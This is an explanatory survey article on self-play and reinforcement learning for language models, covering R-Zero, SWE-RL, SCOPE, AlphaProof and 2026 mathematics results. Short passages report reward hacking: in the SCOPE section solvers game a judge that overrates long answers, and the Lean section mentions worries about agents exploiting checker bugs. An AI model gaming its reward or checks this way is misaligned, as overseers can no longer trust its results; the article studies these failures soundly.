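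The system discards programs that crash, use risky software packages or give different results when run twice. If the solver's average success rate on a task is $\bar r$, the proposer's basic reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, and one it gets right half the time earns 0.5. The reward therefore favours tasks the solver can only just manage, which are harder than the ones the learnability score favours.

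Zhao and colleagues trained a coding version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, although it practised only on code. Its overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Larger models gained more. The gain was 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps.

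The "zero" in the title means that the training used no human-written practice problems. The Qwen models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code, and the result depends on that earlier training. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points from self-play, compared with 4.5 from human-written problems.

### Why R-Zero got worse

Python can check the output of a program, but it can't check the answer to a maths problem written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without an outside checker. They trained two copies of a model separately, a challenger that writes maths problems and a solver that answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer counts as the correct one. If a share $p$ of the answers agree with it, the challenger earns

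$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty if the problem is worded much like others in the same batch. A problem on which five of the ten answers agree earns 1 before the penalty, and one on which nine agree earns 0.2. The solver then trains only on problems where between three and seven answers agree.

The *R-Zero* project page reports that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters raised its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 48.1 after one round of training, 48.4 after two and 49.1 after three. More than four-fifths of the gain came from the first round. With further training, models of every size got worse, the smaller ones sooner. A model with 0.6 billion parameters performed best after the first round.

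To find out why, Li, Huang and colleagues (*Questioning the Questions*, 2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on the 4-billion-parameter model. They measured its score at 46.2 at the start, 49.1 at its peak in the third round and 34.6 by the tenth.

Many of the challenger's problems had no proper answer because they left out a condition or contained a contradiction. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, check 200 problems from each of the first five rounds. The share of valid problems fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter made this worse because it keeps problems that split the solver's vote, as ambiguous problems tend to do. Only 27.6% of the problems it kept in the fifth round were valid.

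To test whether the invalid problems did harm, the researchers trained one model on 1,273 problems, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The first model finished with an average of 46.5 and the second with 49.9.

The challenger also kept writing the same problems in different words. Three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample of 200 problems that the filter kept in the fifth round. R-Zero's penalty for repetition had little effect because it compares wording, which split the most common type into 22 groups, so each group was small.

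Li, Huang and colleagues propose a remedy called R-Quest, which first trains the solver to answer "invalid" when a problem is flawed. The challenger then loses reward if more than half of the solver's answers are "invalid". To discourage repetition, a fixed copy of the original model compares each new problem with eight others from the batch, and the challenger earns nothing if any of the eight is the same type. If a fraction $q$ of the batch is that type, the problem passes this check with a probability of about $(1-q)^8$, which is 43% when $q$ is 10% and 6% when $q$ is 30%.

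R-Quest reached 51.9 after ten rounds, 17.3 points above R-Zero, but it had already reached 51.6 within the first five. It prevents the collapse, but it hasn't shown that a model can keep improving. It also relies on a better judge than the model itself. The solver learned to recognise flawed problems from GPT-5.6 Sol's labels, which still made up a tenth of its later training.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which applies the method to models that answer questions by searching, reports that performance peaked within about 50 training steps and that later rounds added little or nothing. By contrast, *MM-Zero* (2026), which covers models that also process images, reports that accuracy was still rising after five rounds. It might still have fallen with more training, since R-Zero's model improved for three rounds before it declined.

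### What a closed loop can learn

Self-play can improve a model by using computation to work out the consequences of what it already knows. The common objection that a model can't get new information out of itself overlooks this. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet AlphaZero learned from them how to play better than any human. A proposer can likewise set problems that are easier to write than to solve. For example, multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is quick, but finding the two factors from the product takes much longer.

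The position paper by Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, accepts this and argues that self-play stalls when new tasks stop adding anything the model can learn. To measure that, it uses a recent quantity called epiplexity. For some data $X$, consider every model $P$ within a fixed limit on size and computation, and choose the one that minimises

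$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term, called epiplexity, is the length of the model's description. It measures how much structure is worth storing in order to predict the data. The second term is how much of the data the model still fails to predict. Epiplexity is low for random digits, which no model can predict, and for one sentence repeated a thousand times, which needs only a very short description. It is high for data with a lot of structure that a model of that size can learn.

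In practice, researchers estimate it by training a model on the data and adding up how much the error on each piece fell between its first use in training and the end of training. If the errors on three pieces were 4, 3 and 2 bits at first and the finished model's error is 2 bits on each, the estimate is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 bits.

Liu, Qi and colleagues applied this measure to self-play on Absolute Zero's three kinds of task. Induction tasks contained far more learnable information than the other two kinds. But over successive rounds the amount fluctuated, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems became repetitive.

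They propose three remedies: improving the proposer and the checker along with the solver, giving the model more parameters or more time to think as the tasks become richer, and looking for new material outside the system. The paper doesn't test a system with these remedies, and its small experiments don't justify the "only" in its title. They show one kind of self-play failing while learnable information fluctuated, which doesn't prove that steady growth is necessary or that it would be enough. The researchers also warn that some of the information epiplexity measures may be useless for the task.

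### Planting and repairing bugs

Several systems do use outside material. SPICE (2025) has the proposer write questions whose answers come from documents in a large collection. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) instead adds a few human-written examples to R-Zero's loop.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, make the case for outside material with a thought experiment. A person who could only interact with Python might master the language, but would never learn what is in the world's software projects. Their system therefore practises on real code repositories. One model with 32 billion parameters both plants bugs and repairs them:

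1. In the bug-planting role, the model explores a repository and works out how to run its tests. It then breaks the code and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage.
2. The system checks that the original code passes the tests, that the broken code fails some of them, and that every changed file contributes to the bug.
3. In the repair role, the model receives the broken code and the missing test requirements, but no description of the bug in words. It earns +1 if its repair passes all the tests and −1 otherwise.
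4. If a repair fails, the damaged code that results can become a new, more complicated bug.

The bug-planter loses 1 point if its bug fails the checks and 0.8 if the repair attempts all succeed or all fail. Otherwise, it earns $1 - 1.8s$, where $s$ is the fraction of repair attempts that succeed. It therefore earns 0.775 if one attempt in eight succeeds and 0.1 if half do.

After practising on bugs it had planted itself, the model improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the 731 harder problems of SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a version that practised in the same repositories with human-written bug reports and tests.

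When the researchers simply asked for a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Having it delete large pieces of code worked better, and mixing that with undoing changes from the project's history worked best. Training the model only to repair bugs saved from earlier runs was less effective than training it to both plant and repair them. Basing the bug-planter's reward on the success rate of repairs worked hardly any better than rewarding every valid bug equally. This is surprising, since most of these systems depend on such a reward to keep tasks at the right difficulty. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single success rate is too noisy to teach the model what makes a good bug.

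The word "superintelligent" in the title describes a goal. Wei and colleagues argue that dependence on human-written tasks will eventually hold software agents back, and that AlphaZero became superhuman without any. Their experiments support part of this argument, because tasks the system made itself replaced human bug reports. But none of the results shows software work beyond human ability, and the researchers call the system a first step. The comparison with AlphaZero is also weak, because people wrote the code, tests and project history that the system learns from. A repair earns full reward when the program passes its old tests again, so the model gets no extra reward for writing better software than the original.

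### Writing whole environments

The model that plants bugs can only alter existing programs. In *SPADE* (2026), by Liu, Yu and colleagues, a model writes complete environments as Python programs, including the rules, the possible actions and the reward. One example is a word-guessing game in which the player has six tries and learns after each one which letters were right.

For each environment, the model also writes a hint, such as part of a solution. It then attempts the task with and without the hint, and its reward as designer is the score with the hint minus the score without it. If it succeeds 70% of the time with the hint and 20% without, the reward is 0.5. This difference estimates regret, as in PAIRED, so impossible tasks and easy ones both get no reward. The difference alone wouldn't rule out a task like guessing a random number, where a hint could give away the answer but practice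 would teach nothing.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also found it critical that the designer works from documents drawn from a large collection of training text and can use a memory of earlier environments. With both, a model with 30 billion parameters scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning than it did with the best fixed set of environments. In separate training on tool use, its score rose by 5.7 points on one benchmark and 13.9 on another. During training, the environments changed from simple exercises in one skill to longer tasks with several constraints. The method still depends on human knowledge from the documents.

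### Tasks without a single right answer

A program can't check whether a summary or a research plan is good, so *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a third copy of the model as a judge and keeps it unchanged throughout training. The challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it. The judge reads the same article and writes a list of criteria, such as that the answer should give a certain date. The solver sees only the task and has to search for the information it needs. Its main reward is the share of criteria that its answer meets, and the challenger's reward is highest when the solver meets half the criteria on average.

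Kwan and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on eight benchmarks, including research reports, planning and creative writing. A separate model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the answers, so the solver couldn't raise its scores just by learning the preferences of its own judge. The last column shows the same models after training on about 9,000 prompts prepared in advance:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Prepared prompts |
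|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 41.5 |

Self-play did about as well as the prepared prompts, although every model gained the least in the third round. The challenger also had to keep learning. When the researchers stopped training it after the first round, Qwen3-8B reached only 40.5, because the tasks became too easy.

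Two safeguards kept the models from exploiting the judge. One rejects tasks that are vague or unrelated to the article. Without it, the challenger drifted towards generic tasks, and Qwen3-8B's score fell to 37.4 in the third round. The other reduces the reward for very long answers, which the judge tends to overrate. Without this penalty, the solver cut its reasoning short to leave room for longer answers, and its score fell to 32.8, well below its starting score.

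Writing good criteria was the hardest part of judging. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the criteria with a model half its size lowered the average score by 2.8 points, while changing the size of the model that applied them changed it by at most 0.7. The smaller model's criteria often left out specific facts, so almost any answer on the right topic would pass. SCOPE can use an ordinary model as judge because the judge has access to an article that the solver doesn't. That advantage disappears when nobody has written down what a good answer contains, as with a new scientific theory.

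### Self-play from random weights

All these systems start with a model that has already learned from human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two networks whose weights are random, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language in which any computation is possible in principle. Each program outputs a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), and the learner practises predicting the next byte. For example, a program might output 1, 3, 9, 27, and the learner can predict what follows once it has picked up the rule.

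The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict. But a program can make its output as hard as it likes by adding random bytes, and the learner gains nothing from those. So they chose a reward that compares what a new sequence would teach the learner with what it has recently been learning:

$$r = \left|\left\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(y;\theta_{\text{now}}),\ P \odot (\theta_{\text{half}} - \theta_{\text{now}}) \right\rangle\right|$$

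Here $y$ is the sequence, $\theta_{\text{now}}$ is the learner's current weights, and $\theta_{\text{half}}$ is its weights halfway through the training so far. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ measures how the learner's error on the sequence changes with each weight, and therefore which way training on the sequence would push the weights. $P$ scales each weight's movement by the step size the training algorithm uses for it. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results.

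Suppose the learner had only two weights, and ignore $P$. Since the halfway point, the first weight has risen by 0.4 and the second hasn't changed. A sequence that pushes the first weight up with a strength of 2 earns a reward of 0.8. A sequence earns nothing if it pushes only the second weight, however strongly, or if the learner already predicts it perfectly. Random bytes should earn little, because they push the weights in directions that don't add up to lasting movement. The formula drops the sign, so a sequence that would push the first weight back down also earns a reward. Cowsik and colleagues chose this reward after trying several others on a small scale.

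They then tested the learner on human text, images, speech, music, DNA and code, none of which it had trained on. Its error fell predictably with the amount of computing used, $C$, following the curve

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b}$$

where $E$ is the level that the error approaches and $b$ sets how fast it gets there. The researchers compared their values of $b$ with published ones for models trained directly on each kind of data:

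| Data | $b$ with self-play | $b$ with training on such data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small images | 0.066 or 0.145, depending on the encoding | 0.065–0.10 |
| 8-bit audio | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |

With $b$ at 0.123, ten times as much computing removes about a quarter of the error above $E$. Similar values of $b$ don't mean the models are equally good, because self-play approaches a higher $E$. Number sequences and language share patterns such as repetition and nesting, but practising on number sequences can't teach a model that Paris is the capital of France. So Cowsik and colleagues don't present the method as a replacement for natural data.

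To see what the generator contributed, the researchers trained other learners on programs drawn at random from the same language, with shorter ones more likely. These learners improved much more slowly. The researchers also searched 164 million random programs for five familiar kinds of mathematical sequence and found only the simplest, in which each number exceeds the last by a fixed amount. The self-play generator was writing programs for geometric sequences by round 256 and for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512. New learners predicted natural data better when trained on the output of later generators, and the epiplexity of that output rose steadily, as Liu, Qi and colleagues say it should.

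However, training learners on sequences from artificial grammars, which people had designed to have nested structure, was simpler and led to better predictions of text and code than self-play. Self-play led to better predictions of images, music and speech.

Cowsik and colleagues never used natural data to update the weights, but they did use it to choose settings such as the learning rate, picking those that gave the lowest error on web text and DNA. This gives the method a little outside guidance, but it can't explain the advantage over random programs, because the researchers tuned the random-program version in the same way.

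A more serious limitation is that all the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, making them less than a hundredth the size of the 4-billion-parameter model that R-Zero trained. Nobody knows whether the curves continue in models large enough to be useful. The researchers also tried self-play as preparation for ordinary training. A prepared model needed 320 million bytes of natural audio to finish training, while one starting from random weights needed 496 million. This comparison doesn't count the computing used for self-play. By the end of training, the difference in error between the two had shrunk considerably.

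## Has practice against a proof checker brought superhuman mathematics?

R-Zero's model, which trained on its own maths problems, got worse because nothing reliable checked the problems or the answers. A proof checker can supply that check. DeepMind's AlphaProof practised against one and reached silver-medal level in a school competition in 2024. In 2026, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic settled problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis. But the companies have said little about how they trained these models, so AlphaProof remains the clearest evidence of what practice against a checker can do.

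### Proving a theorem as a game

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. The state of the game is a list of goals still to be proved, with the assumptions available for each. A move, which Lean users call a tactic, is a proof step that changes the list. For example, Lean defines addition by two rules: $n + 0 = n$, and $n + (k+1) = (n+k) + 1$. A player who wants to show that $0 + n = n$ for every whole number from 0 upwards could proceed like this:

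| Move | What remains to be proved |
|---|---|
| Start | $0 + n = n$ for every $n$ |
| Use induction on $n$ | $0 + 0 = 0$, and also $0 + (k+1) = k+1$, assuming $0 + k = k$ |
| Apply the first rule | $0 + (k+1) = k+1$, assuming $0 + k = k$ |
| Apply the second rule | $(0+k) + 1 = k+1$, assuming $0 + k = k$ |
| Use the assumption | Nothing |

If a move doesn't apply, Lean returns an error and the list stays the same. At the end, a small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof. The language-model judge in SCOPE tended to overrate long answers, but length and confident wording don't affect the kernel's check.

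The kernel can still have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), a Lean developer, writes that AI models became very good at finding them that year, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. Breitner hadn't seen an agent try this without being asked. Lean users guard against it by running important proofs through several independently written checkers. Breitner has also built a checker that is mathematically proven never to accept a false proof.

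### How AlphaProof learned

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, describe how AlphaProof learned to play this game. Its network started by learning from human text, code and Lean proofs. Training then had three main parts:

1. **Translation.** A version of Gemini turned about a million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements.
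2. **Search.** AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, using its network to suggest moves and a tree search like AlphaZero's to look ahead.
3. **Learning.** When Lean accepted a proof or disproof, the network trained on it, which helped the next searches solve harder problems.

The translator often made mistakes, but they did less damage than R-Zero's flawed problems. A mistranslated statement is still precise, and Lean accepts only valid proofs of it. If the mistake made the statement false, AlphaProof could earn its reward by disproving it.

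The search differs from AlphaZero's because one move can leave several goals, and the program has to prove all of them. AlphaProof loses a point for each step, so a goal that needs three more steps is worth −3. If a move leaves one goal that needs three steps and another that needs ten, the position is worth −10, the value of the harder goal. This favours moves that split a problem into manageable parts.

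Some problems were so hard that AlphaProof never found a proof and had nothing to learn from. For each of these, it generated millions of variants and trained on them before returning to the original. If the original was a statement about every whole number, a variant might cover only even numbers or have a weaker conclusion. AlphaProof could solve some of the variants, and what it learned from them might help with the original. POET's walkers similarly learned to handle difficult courses by first training on related ones.

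Google DeepMind (2024) tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. People first translated the problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, and a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, far longer than the students had. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores from models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

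### The results of 2026

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number grew barely faster than $n$, more slowly than $n^{1+\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta$ above zero. The model showed that some arrangements have more pairs than that. The tools it used already existed, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, though nobody seems to have applied them to this problem. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

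In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning a point where the solution to the equations for fluid motion stops being smooth.

On 6 October, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model had attempted, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems attempted. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements.

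On 18 October, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents this proof and another showing that the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about hard computing problems, is false. Local smoothing also implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle, which people had proved only in two and three dimensions.

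The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and published on 20 November. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as an ordinary paper. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. The communities confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*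 (2026) also showed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption hidden in the code.

### What the developers have disclosed

Lean could have helped in three ways: as a training environment, as a source of feedback while a model looked for a proof, or as a check on the finished proof. Public information covers mainly the third:

| Result | Known role of Lean | What is known about training |
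|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | None; outside mathematicians checked the proof | General-purpose model, not trained specifically for mathematics |
| Navier–Stokes | Another model translated the finished proof | Training began in late August and continued during the attempt |
| Release of 6 October | Check on some of the finished proofs | Not disclosed |
| Local smoothing | Check completed the day after the proof | Not disclosed |
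| Riemann hypothesis | Language of the published proof; role in the search unclear | Not disclosed |

OpenAI also says that nobody had set up the unit distance model to search through proof strategies. It was one of many models that developers test on open problems, and it happened to solve this one. Although the model was "not trained specifically for mathematics", it may still have had mathematical training. Nvidia's reports show that general-purpose models commonly practise on mathematics alongside code and other subjects.

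The Navier–Stokes model found its proof after 88 hours. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 more hours to write and check the Lean version, according to the OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Lean therefore doesn't appear to have guided the discovery, although the first model may have practised with it earlier.

What the model had learned from is also disputed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly in OpenAI's Codex. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied accessing their data to solve the problem, but couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

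OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the computing used for each result in the 6 October release and summaries of the model's reasoning on ten problems, but no information about training. Leech and colleagues found that about 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, so a proof checker had evidently not accepted all of the model's proofs before release.

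In August, Anthropic gave a clearer example of models using Lean during a task, when a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The agents wrote intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. Anthropic says that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line goal. But Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents had a known route to follow. The project shows that models can complete very long tasks in Lean, but not that Lean helps them discover new mathematics.

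### Practice, human text or search

AlphaProof is direct evidence that verified practice can improve a system's mathematics. It learned from proofs it had found itself, and practising on variants of a problem let it solve problems it couldn't solve before. But it didn't surpass the best human competitors, let alone research mathematicians. The models of 2026 solved problems that no mathematician had, but outsiders can't tell how much of their ability came from verified practice. It probably contributed, since Google and other developers include mathematics in their reinforcement learning. That training doesn't require Lean if the answer can be checked without it, as a number can.

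Human writing clearly contributed too. All of these models had first learned from human mathematics, whereas AlphaZero began with the rules of Go and random moves. The unit distance proof combined existing tools, and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics work, said that the model had "just executed like an amazing mathematician." The Riemann proof extends a method that people had developed for a related problem. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising setting before Claude went far beyond him. A model that has read most of the literature can combine ideas that few people would know, even if practice taught it how to use them.

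Search made a large difference in some cases. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI ran up to 10,000 agents at once, and they produced about 130 billion tokens. Anthropic had earlier run a smaller search in its work on the zeta function. In August, Claude improved the known result on the proportion of zeros on the critical line, as a by-product of an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. All 650 ideas from its first round had failed. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* describes one agent that spent three and a half hours on an assigned idea, found that it didn't work, and then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions hadn't suggested.

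But a huge search can't explain all the results. OpenAI says that an average result in its October release took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate that this is between 1 and 20 million tokens, so Navier–Stokes took at least 6,500 times as many. Even if each failed attempt used as much computing as a success, the total would be only about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per published result. The model must therefore have been very capable before it started on these problems. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it got that way mainly through text or practice.

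Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). That inference is reasonable if practice against tests produced most of the model's ability. It is weaker if the model depended on centuries of written mathematics, because many testable fields have no comparable literature. To separate the two, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without verified practice and compare them on new problems. Nobody has published such a comparison for a model at this level.

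### What mathematics shares with Go

Checking a result is fast and certain in both Go and Lean. The rules of Go determine the winner, and Lean determines whether a proof is valid. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof took less than a day to check. A program can also look ahead accurately in Lean, as in Go, because Lean computes exactly what remains to be proved after each move. Neither has a sim-to-real gap, since a proof that is valid in Lean is valid outside it too.

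Mathematics, however, has no opponent like the one in Go, where a program can play a copy of itself. The copy is a suitable challenge in every game, and one side nearly always wins. A mathematician can work for years on a false statement, or on a true one without finding a proof, and Lean gives no partial credit for coming close. AlphaProof needed 80 million translated statements and millions of variants to make up for this. The translated statements came from human problems, so people still supplied much of the challenge that an opponent provides in Go.

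Mathematics also has no fixed goal. Every game of Go is about surrounding territory, but in mathematics somebody has to choose which theorem to prove and state it correctly. The checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, which is why the Lean and Mathlib communities compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in their library. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is important, so an agent rewarded only for accepted proofs could keep proving trivial ones, such as the sums of pairs of large numbers. Mathematicians also invent definitions and ask new questions, and the checker doesn't reward that work.

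## Does this training create new abilities, and do they carry over to other tasks?

OpenAI and Anthropic haven't shown how much of their models' mathematical ability came from reinforcement learning. Researchers can compare smaller, public models before and after this training. They have mostly found that it makes a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, and that it adds new skills only under certain conditions. Training in one environment often improves a model's performance in others, but by much less.

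### Pass@k

The usual test score is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. A higher score could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems or that it has become more consistent on old ones. To separate the two, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

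Suppose a test has ten problems. Before training, a model has a 5% chance of solving any of them on each attempt. After training, it has a 50% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. Its average scores are:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| After training | 30% | 56% | 60% | 60% |

The trained model is six times as good as the original on a single attempt, but the curves cross at 18 attempts, after which the original does better. The trained model can no longer solve four of the problems.

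In a real test nobody knows $p$, so researchers collect $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ would include a correct one:

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With one correct answer in four attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossing curves in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment they trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

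| Training steps | 0 | 150 | 300 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Pass@256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 63.9% |

Pass@256 fell even on the problems the model had practised, from 67.2% to 64.3%. In a separate test on 30 problems from a school competition, the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

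With hundreds of attempts, a model may guess the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the model's reasoning on the problems it solved least often, and found at least one valid solution for most of them. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because a program has to pass every test.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already writes. An unfamiliar line of reasoning seldom turns up, and when it does it is usually wrong, so training makes it rarer still. Imitating a stronger model's solutions avoids this problem, and it raised the whole pass@k curve. More recently, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reported the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-14B, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

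### Does longer training help?

ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 3,000 steps. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites it as the main evidence for the optimistic view that training can create new abilities, because the model learned to solve some puzzles that its base model did poorly on.

A larger test gave a less favourable result, although the team included some of ProRL's developers. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the ProRL model with its base model on 3,404 questions, allowing over a thousand attempts at each question. The trained model solved 48 questions that the base model never did, but failed on 175 that the base model solved, a net loss of 127. An earlier version of ProRL gained 36 and lost 163, which is the same net loss.

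Many of the gains in reliability were nonetheless large. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right on its first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the base model, though both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% on the first attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%.

Whether a change like the one in graph colouring counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the model gets. Random moves would eventually reproduce any AlphaZero game, so with unlimited attempts no training adds anything. Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. For anyone using the agent, that is a new ability,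 regardless of its pass@k score on individual steps.

### When training adds something new

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used models with only 100 million parameters so that they could control all of the training data. They first trained the models on word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning then improved pass@1 on problems of this length but never pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20. The benefit disappeared if the training problems were too hard. The earlier study by Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which make up much of the text that models learn from,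 so its base models had little room to gain new abilities.

Sun and colleagues taught a model to solve a kind of puzzle it had failed in all 128 attempts. They based the puzzles on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about building factories that sort robots, and rewrote them in a new programming language so the model couldn't have seen solutions. Ordinary training failed because the model never earned a reward. So the researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%. This is the clearest case of a new skill, but it needed a task with useful partial credit, which a mathematical proof or a business plan may not have.

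More attempts per problem can also help. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has an 8% chance of containing a success to learn from, and a batch of 512 has a 92% chance. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) made this change to the ProRL model after it had stopped improving, and its scores began to rise again. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that training first strengthens common correct answers at the expense of rare ones. They argue that once the common answers can hardly get more likely, a rare but better answer may start to gain probability. ProRL's unchanged net loss suggests that extra training steps alone don't guarantee this.

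Another approach is to give models outside help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a teacher's solutions to about 20 hard problems in each of three rounds, followed by reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The new ideas came from the teacher, so this doesn't show that a model can find them alone.

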